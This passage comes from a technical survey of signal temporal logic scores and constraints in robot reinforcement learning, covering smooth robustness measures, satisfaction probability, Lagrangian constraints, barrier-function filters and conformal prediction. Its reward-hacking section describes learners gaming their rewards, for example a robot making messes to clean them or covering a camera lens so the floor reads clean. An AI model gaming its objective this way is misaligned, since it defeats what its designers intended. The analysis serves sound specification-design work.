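In the last two columns, the exact score is higher for the run with parts 0.2 and 0.5, while the arithmetic-geometric mean is higher for the one with 0.1 and 0.9. If the first part is the clearance from a wall, a learner that maximises the mean will give up clearance for progress elsewhere. The mean of 0.45 doesn't measure how much disturbance the run can tolerate, since a drop of 0.1 in the first part is enough to reach the boundary. With the second part at 0.9, the mean approaches 0.38 as the first part falls towards zero, then jumps to 0 at the boundary. Because "eventually" averages over the window, a run also scores higher by staying in the goal for many steps, even if the formula requires only one visit.

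*Generalized Mean Robustness for Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2025) extends the idea to a family of scores with adjustable parameters. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) tests a member of this family in which every part and time step counts. It notes that a positive value certifies that the specification is satisfied, but generally not by what margin. At the parameters' extreme values, only the most critical part counts, as with the exact score. Mehdipour and colleagues describe this version as useful for safety-critical control.

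Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no score for "and" can always have the right sign, return x when every part equals x, and be smooth everywhere. With two parts, if one is zero and the other is positive, the formula is on the boundary between true and false, so the score must be zero. If both parts start at zero, raising either one alone therefore leaves the score at zero. A smooth score would then also have zero slope at that point when both parts rise together, but the second condition requires it to rise as fast as they do.

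*Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (Uzun, Elango and colleagues, 2024) constructs a score that is smooth and has the right sign. *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses this construction because it spreads the derivative over many parts and time steps. By the theorem, when all the parts have the same value, such a score can't always return that value, so its size near zero doesn't measure the margin.

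Varnai and Dimarogonas designed a score that keeps this property and the right sign, and is smooth wherever a single part is the smallest. When all parts are equal, improving any one of them raises the score. But the score can also fall when a part improves. With the setting from their experiments and one of two parts fixed at −1, raising the other from −1 to −0.6 raises the score from −1 to −0.92, but raising it further to 0 lowers the score to −0.97.

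One experiment tested the scores on a simulated robot that had to visit each of two nearby regions at least once every four seconds. The learning algorithm ran 25 times per setting, with different amounts of guidance from a controller that steered the robot towards the regions. The table gives the share of runs that found a feasible solution.

| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
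|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas's score | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Among successful runs, those using the new score reached satisfaction 20 to 25% sooner than those using the exact one. Without guidance, 21 runs succeeded with the exact score and 15 with the new one, a gap that could be due to chance. On this task, masking slowed learning but didn't make it less likely to succeed. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that the arithmetic-geometric mean did poorly because it has jumps and gives too much reward for large gains in one part.

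### Mean robustness and satisfaction probability

When outcomes are random, a learner that maximises the score maximises its mean over many runs, and a policy with a high mean can still fail often. A policy that scores 1 with probability 0.7 and −0.5 otherwise has a mean of 0.55, yet it violates the formula 30% of the time. The learner would prefer it to a policy that always scores 0.2 and so never violates the formula.

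Bozkurt and colleagues don't optimise mean robustness because it can favour policies that score very well on a few runs but often violate the formula. They maximise the satisfaction probability instead and report mean robustness as an additional measure. When averaging, they count negative scores as zero so that a few very bad runs don't dominate. The first policy would average 0.7 by that measure, so the satisfaction rate they report alongside it is essential. Wang and colleagues also treat the two objectives as separate problems. They train some policies to maximise the chance of tolerating a delay and others to maximise the mean of the worst score over all delays up to a limit.

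The planner of Kapoor and colleagues scores each plan on a single predicted future, roughly the average one, so it maximises neither quantity. In a narrow corridor where noise pushes a robot into one wall or the other, the average path runs safely down the middle, and the plan would be scored as safe even though the robot hits a wall. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a single prediction was enough in their tasks because the noise didn't change over time.

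Mean robustness can still be the better training signal, as in the harder grid test of Aksaray and colleagues, because it gives partial credit for near misses. A designer could train on robustness and then choose between policies by their satisfaction rate. Another option is to cap the score. With a cap of 0.2, the safe policy above would average 0.2 and the other −0.01.

### Reward hacking under a formula

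Reward hacking occurs when a learner earns a high reward in a way its designer did not intend. Li and colleagues repeat a well-known example in which an office robot, rewarded for each mess it cleans up, learns to make messes so that it can clean them. Kapoor and colleagues write that researchers have "addressed" reward hacking by specifying tasks in temporal logic.

A formula can make the reward match the written requirement, because a positive exact score proves that the run met the formula. Surrogate rewards and averages over runs can break that match, as the earlier examples show. No score can ensure that the written requirement matches what the designer wanted.

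Suppose the office robot must satisfy "every mess is cleaned within ten steps". It no longer earns extra reward for each mess it cleans, so it has no reason to make messes just to clean them up. But the formula still permits messes, so if the quickest route to its next job knocks over a bin, the robot can take that route and clean up afterwards. The robot can also exploit the predicates, because in practice the learner's state comes from sensors. If "the floor is clean" means that the camera detects no litter, the robot can satisfy it by covering the lens.

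Published specifications have similar gaps. In the easier arm task of Li and colleagues, the tip had to be "eventually always" within 0.2 of the goal. In a finite episode, the tip meets this requirement if it is within that distance at the last step, and the score for this part is the goal margin at that step. An arm that arrives at the last step can therefore score as well as one that stayed at the goal for most of the episode.

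Kapoor and colleagues' cruise controller was supposed to follow an erratic car safely. Its formula required the distance between the cars to be "eventually always" between 15 and 50, which a run can satisfy even if the cars come dangerously close earlier. We can't tell from the average score whether that happened. A second clause requiring a minimum distance at all times would rule it out, but the designer has to think of adding it.

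Li and colleagues did add such clauses in the harder arm task. "Visit the first goal, then the second, then the third" holds if the arm makes those visits in that order at some point, whatever other visits it makes. They therefore prohibited visiting the second or third goal before the first, visiting the third before the second, and returning to any goal. Designers don't always see the problem in advance. For the hand-built reward machine, they added the formula for being stuck only after some trained policies had got stuck.

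## Imposing the formula as a constraint

When a robot should save fuel and must keep clear of obstacles, a designer can combine both aims in one reward with a penalty for violations. If the penalty is too small, the learner will accept violations to gain more reward, like the drone that clips the wall. If the reward includes the robustness score itself, the robot may also burn fuel to gain more clearance than the formula requires. Under a constraint, the learner instead looks for the policy that uses the least fuel among those that satisfy the formula.

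Methods apply the constraint at different times. Some aim for a policy that meets it on average after training, some correct every action from the first episode, and some test the finished policy. The timing matters because a learner makes mistakes during training. Li and colleagues let their simulated arm enter obstacles while it trained, which did no damage. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) points out that on a real robot, violations during training can interrupt learning and force a person to step in.

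### A limit on the average

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has two expected sums. The learner maximises one and must keep the other above a threshold. Ikemoto and Ushio, in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, start from the history-extended state and solve

maximise J(π) subject to J_STL(π) ≥ l

Here J(π) is the expected discounted sum of ordinary rewards, such as fuel savings, under the policy π. J_STL(π) is the same kind of sum for the surrogate reward of Aksaray and colleagues, and l is the threshold.

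Standard algorithms maximise a single quantity, so Ikemoto and Ushio combine the two:

J(π) + κ (J_STL(π) − l)

The weight κ, a Lagrange multiplier, changes during training. In its simplest form, the update with a small step size η is

κ ← max(0, κ + η (l − J_STL(π)))

κ rises while the formula's sum is below the threshold, giving the formula more weight relative to fuel, and falls once the sum is above it, giving fuel more weight. The designer therefore chooses a threshold instead of a weight.

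Neither sum is known during training, so two neural networks, called critics, each estimate one. The algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the fuel estimate plus κ times the formula estimate. It also updates κ from the formula estimate, so if that estimate is too high, the constraint appears to be met when it isn't. Overestimation seems to have affected the results, since an algorithm with no protection against it ended far below the threshold, while two algorithms that train critics in pairs and use the lower estimate reached it.

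Ikemoto and Ushio tested the method on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a square area. One formula required that, at every step from 0 to 900, the robot visit each of two regions within the next 99 steps. Another required it to enter one of the regions by step 450 and stay there for 49 steps. They trained for 600,000 steps per run, with 10 random seeds per setting.

The history-extended state for repeated visits holds 100 past states of three numbers each, or 300 inputs. With these inputs, the policy failed to get better at satisfying the formula. Replacing the history with the current state and one flag for each region cut the inputs to five, and the policy then learned the task.

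An untrained robot rarely satisfies either formula by chance, but it can save fuel immediately by standing still. Ikemoto and Ushio therefore pre-trained the policy on the formula alone for 300,000 steps before adding the fuel cost. Without pre-training, the policy for repeated visits approached its threshold slowly, and κ grew so large that the fuel cost hardly mattered. The policy for staying in a region remained far below its threshold. With pre-training, both policies came close to their thresholds. The success rate, measured on 100 test runs at a time, rose with the surrogate sum.

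The constraint uses only the sign of the robustness score, so a window in which the robot barely enters both regions counts the same as one in which it drives to their centres.

The threshold is also a loose substitute for the formula, because a policy can meet it and still be certain to violate the formula. For repeated visits, the threshold was −40 and the discount factor was 0.99, so a violation at step k subtracts 0.99ᵏ from the discounted sum. Violating the requirement at every step that the formula checks, from 99 to 1,000, would subtract about 37. The sum also includes the steps before 99, when the robot is still on its way to the regions, and an approach of 35 steps would subtract about 30. But violations at every step from 500 to 1,000 would subtract only about 0.65 more, which leaves the total above −40.

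The success rate may have risen anyway because the five inputs don't include the time, so a policy that keeps up its visits early in a run can't learn to stop them at step 500.

For the other formula, the threshold is too strict. A robot that enters a region at step 300 and stays until the end satisfies the formula, but its surrogate sum is about 2.3, below the threshold of 35.

Other work applies the same approach to related logics. *ILCL* (2025) infers the formula from demonstrations, adds the state of an automaton to the learner's state, and distributes the whole-trajectory constraint across individual steps. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses linear temporal logic, whose propositions are either true or false, and caps the multiplier. The cap also limits the penalty for violations, so a large enough gain in reward could again outweigh one.

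### Correcting each action

A barrier function b is nonnegative on safe states, and a rule limits how fast it may fall. Suppose a robot is 1.0 from an obstacle and must stay at least 0.5 away, so its margin b is 0.5. If the margin must keep at least 80% of its value at each step, it can fall no lower than 0.4 on the next step. The learner proposes to advance by 0.3, which would leave a margin of 0.2, so a filter cuts the advance to 0.1. The next advance can be at most 0.08, and the one after that 0.064, so the robot slows down and never crosses the limit.

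In *Control Barrier Functions for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2019) let the safe region change over time to enforce deadlines. In one example, a system starts 10 units from a target point and must come within 5 units of it at some time between 5 and 15. They require that its distance never exceed 10 − t/3 at any time t. This bound shrinks from 10 at the start to 5 at time 15, so a system that respects it must meet the deadline. The bound also forces the system to make steady progress, even if waiting would suit its main task better.

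To enforce an "and", the method combines the barrier functions of its parts with the log-sum-exp minimum, so if the combined function is nonnegative, every part is too. It drops each bound when its time window closes, so that bound no longer restricts the system. At every moment, the controller computes the smallest control input that satisfies the barrier constraint. In a simulation with five robots, this computation took 5 milliseconds on average.

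The theorem guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the formula, given an exact model, no disturbances, and unlimited control inputs that can move the state in any direction. It covers only formulas without "or" and without nested temporal operators. It also excludes some simple tasks, such as staying at least 15 from the point (50, 50) while coming within 10 of (90, 90). When the obstacle lies directly between the robot and the goal, the two parts of the formula can push the robot in opposite directions with equal strength, and there may be no input that obeys the rule.

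Later work relaxes some of these limits. *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) uses spatiotemporal tubes to cover all STL formulas. *Safety-Critical Control Under Timed Reach–Avoid Specifications* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks that combine a deadline with obstacles. It computes the safe region from a backup controller during the run, so the designer doesn't have to specify it beforehand.

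None of this requires a learner, but the same rule can filter a learner's actions. Yüksel and colleagues keep the formula out of the reward and enforce it throughout training. Their barrier function for visiting a moving target is the time to spare:

b = T − (d + vT) / (u − w)

The robot can still reach the target in time if the margin T(u − v − w) − d is at least zero, where T is the number of steps left, d is the distance to the target, u and v are the top speeds of the robot and the target, and w is the strongest disturbance, with speeds and disturbance measured in distance per step. With 60 steps left, a distance of 20, u = 1.1, v = 0.2 and w = 0.1, the robot can close a distance of at least 48, which leaves a margin of 28. The robot can explore while the margin is large, and the safety filter steers it towards the target as the margin shrinks.

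If there are several visits to make, an algorithm finds a feasible order, and the filter acts on the visit with the least time to spare. Yüksel and colleagues favour orders with fewer repeat visits because these leave more time for exploration. For "visit either charger", the algorithm chooses the charger that leaves more time to spare.

In the first simulation, a robot had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps. It satisfied the formula in 99.56% of cases during training. In the second simulation, the robot had to reach two randomly moving targets, each by its own deadline, stay at each for 10 steps, and visit a charger every 110 steps. The satisfaction rate was 95.2%. In both simulations, the robot earned less reward than an unconstrained learner because it had to leave the high-reward area to make its visits.

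The guarantee is weaker than satisfaction of the formula. If the robot can't obey the rule within its speed limit, the filter relaxes the rule by an amount ε. By the theorem, a visit is then at most ε/c steps late, where c is the rate at which the rule lets b fall. Yüksel and colleagues report that the failures were mainly late visits of this kind. But ε depends on what happens during the run, so the theorem doesn't give a fixed limit on lateness in advance.

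The proof also leaves the disturbance out of the robot's motion. For a stationary target, with u = 1.1 and w = 0.1 as before, the rule requires a speed of 1.0 towards the target when there is no time to spare, but a disturbance in the opposite direction reduces this to 0.9. The robot then falls behind even though ε is zero. A corrected bound adds w/((u − w)c) to the possible lateness, or 0.1/c steps in this example.

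The method also assumes that the robot can set its velocity directly in any direction. Unlike the learner, the filter needs a model, and it must stay on after training for the guarantee to apply.

A filter can also be added to a trained policy without retraining it. In *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Fawn and Scheutz (2025) trained a policy to move an object to random goals on an empty table and then added obstacles. They use the formula to compute a field that is 0 at the goal, 1 at the obstacles, and smooth in between. The filter accepts a velocity only if it moves the robot down this field fast enough, and otherwise substitutes the nearest velocity that does.

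They demonstrate this on a simulated robot arm and describe the initial trials as successful, but give no success rates. The formal guarantee comes from the theory of continuous fields. The implementation approximates the field on a grid, and they prove no theorem for that approximation. Their formulas exclude "or" and nested temporal operators. The field depends only on position, so the filter doesn't enforce deadlines by itself.

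### Testing the finished policy

An engineer can test the finished policy without a model of the system. Suppose they run the policy 99 times and sort the robustness scores. The score of a new run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the fifth-lowest of the 99 only if it takes one of the five lowest places, and the probability of that is 5%. The fifth-lowest score is therefore a lower bound on the new run's score with probability at least 95%. If that bound is positive, the new run satisfies the formula with at least the same probability.

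This is an application of conformal prediction, a statistical method surveyed in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). Masking does no harm here, because nobody uses the score to improve the policy. A 95% bound requires at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 the bound is the lowest score. The runs must be new, because picking the best of several policies on the same runs makes the bound too optimistic.

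The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineer could have drawn, so the true probability for any particular set may be higher or lower. Under the distribution that Lindemann and colleagues give, it is below 95% for about 44% of sets and below 91% for about 5%. An engineer who wants more assurance can use the second-lowest score instead. The true probability is then at least 95% for about 96% of sets.

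Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that balanced a pole on a cart. For 228 steps, the pole's angle had to stay within 0.2 of upright and the cart within 4.5 of the centre. They repeated the procedure 500 times with 100, 300 or 500 runs each. The average lower bound was about 0.113 in every case, and 95% to 95.6% of new runs scored above their bounds.

If conditions change after the test, the bound may no longer hold. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) lowers the bound to allow for changes up to a certain size, which someone has to choose.

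A policy with a 95% bound could fail in 50 of 1,000 runs even under unchanged conditions. Lindemann and colleagues therefore propose monitoring each run as well. A model predicts the rest of the run and its final score, and earlier runs show how much such predictions tend to overestimate the score. If the predicted score is 0.4 and the overestimate is at most 0.15 with probability 95%, the final score is at least 0.25 with the same probability.

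In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) use conformal prediction to choose actions. They trained a policy to control the throttle of a simulated F-16. The basic formula required the airspeed to stay within 5% of its target during the last 10 seconds of a one-minute run. Their shield predicts the next airspeed with a linear model, adds an error margin calibrated on earlier runs, and repeats the prediction for six steps. It then looks for a throttle setting that keeps the worst-case score positive.

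The table compares the shield with the policy alone and with a simple filter that limits how fast the throttle can change. It gives the share of 20 runs that satisfied the formula. The harder conditions had a narrower permitted band and larger disturbances.

| Conditions | Policy alone | Rate limit | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, 5% band | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild, 4% band | 100% | 100% | 100% |
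| Moderate, 3% band | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong, 2% band | 60% | 75% | 95% |

In the hardest case, the shield succeeded in 19 runs, the rate limit in 15, and the policy alone in 12. The gap between the shield and the policy alone is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between the shield and the rate limit could be. The shield and the rate limit had the same mean robustness, 0.017, despite their different success rates. In a separate test under nominal conditions, the shield slowed the response to a new target speed from 2.3 to 6.3 seconds.

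Beirami and Islam describe the result as a strong probabilistic safety guarantee, but the calibration covers much less than the formula. The error margin is meant to hold for 70% of one-step predictions, not for whole runs. They also calibrated it under nominal conditions without the shield. The shield changes the control inputs, which Lindemann and colleagues warn can invalidate this kind of calibration.

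Ranking the scores of the shielded runs avoids both problems. In the hardest case, only one of the 20 runs violated the formula, so the second-lowest score was positive. If Beirami and Islam did not tune the shield on these runs, a new run under the same conditions scores below that value with probability at most 2 in 21, averaged over possible sets of 20 runs. It therefore satisfies the formula with probability at least 90%. The same calculation for the policy alone gives a lower bound of 57%.
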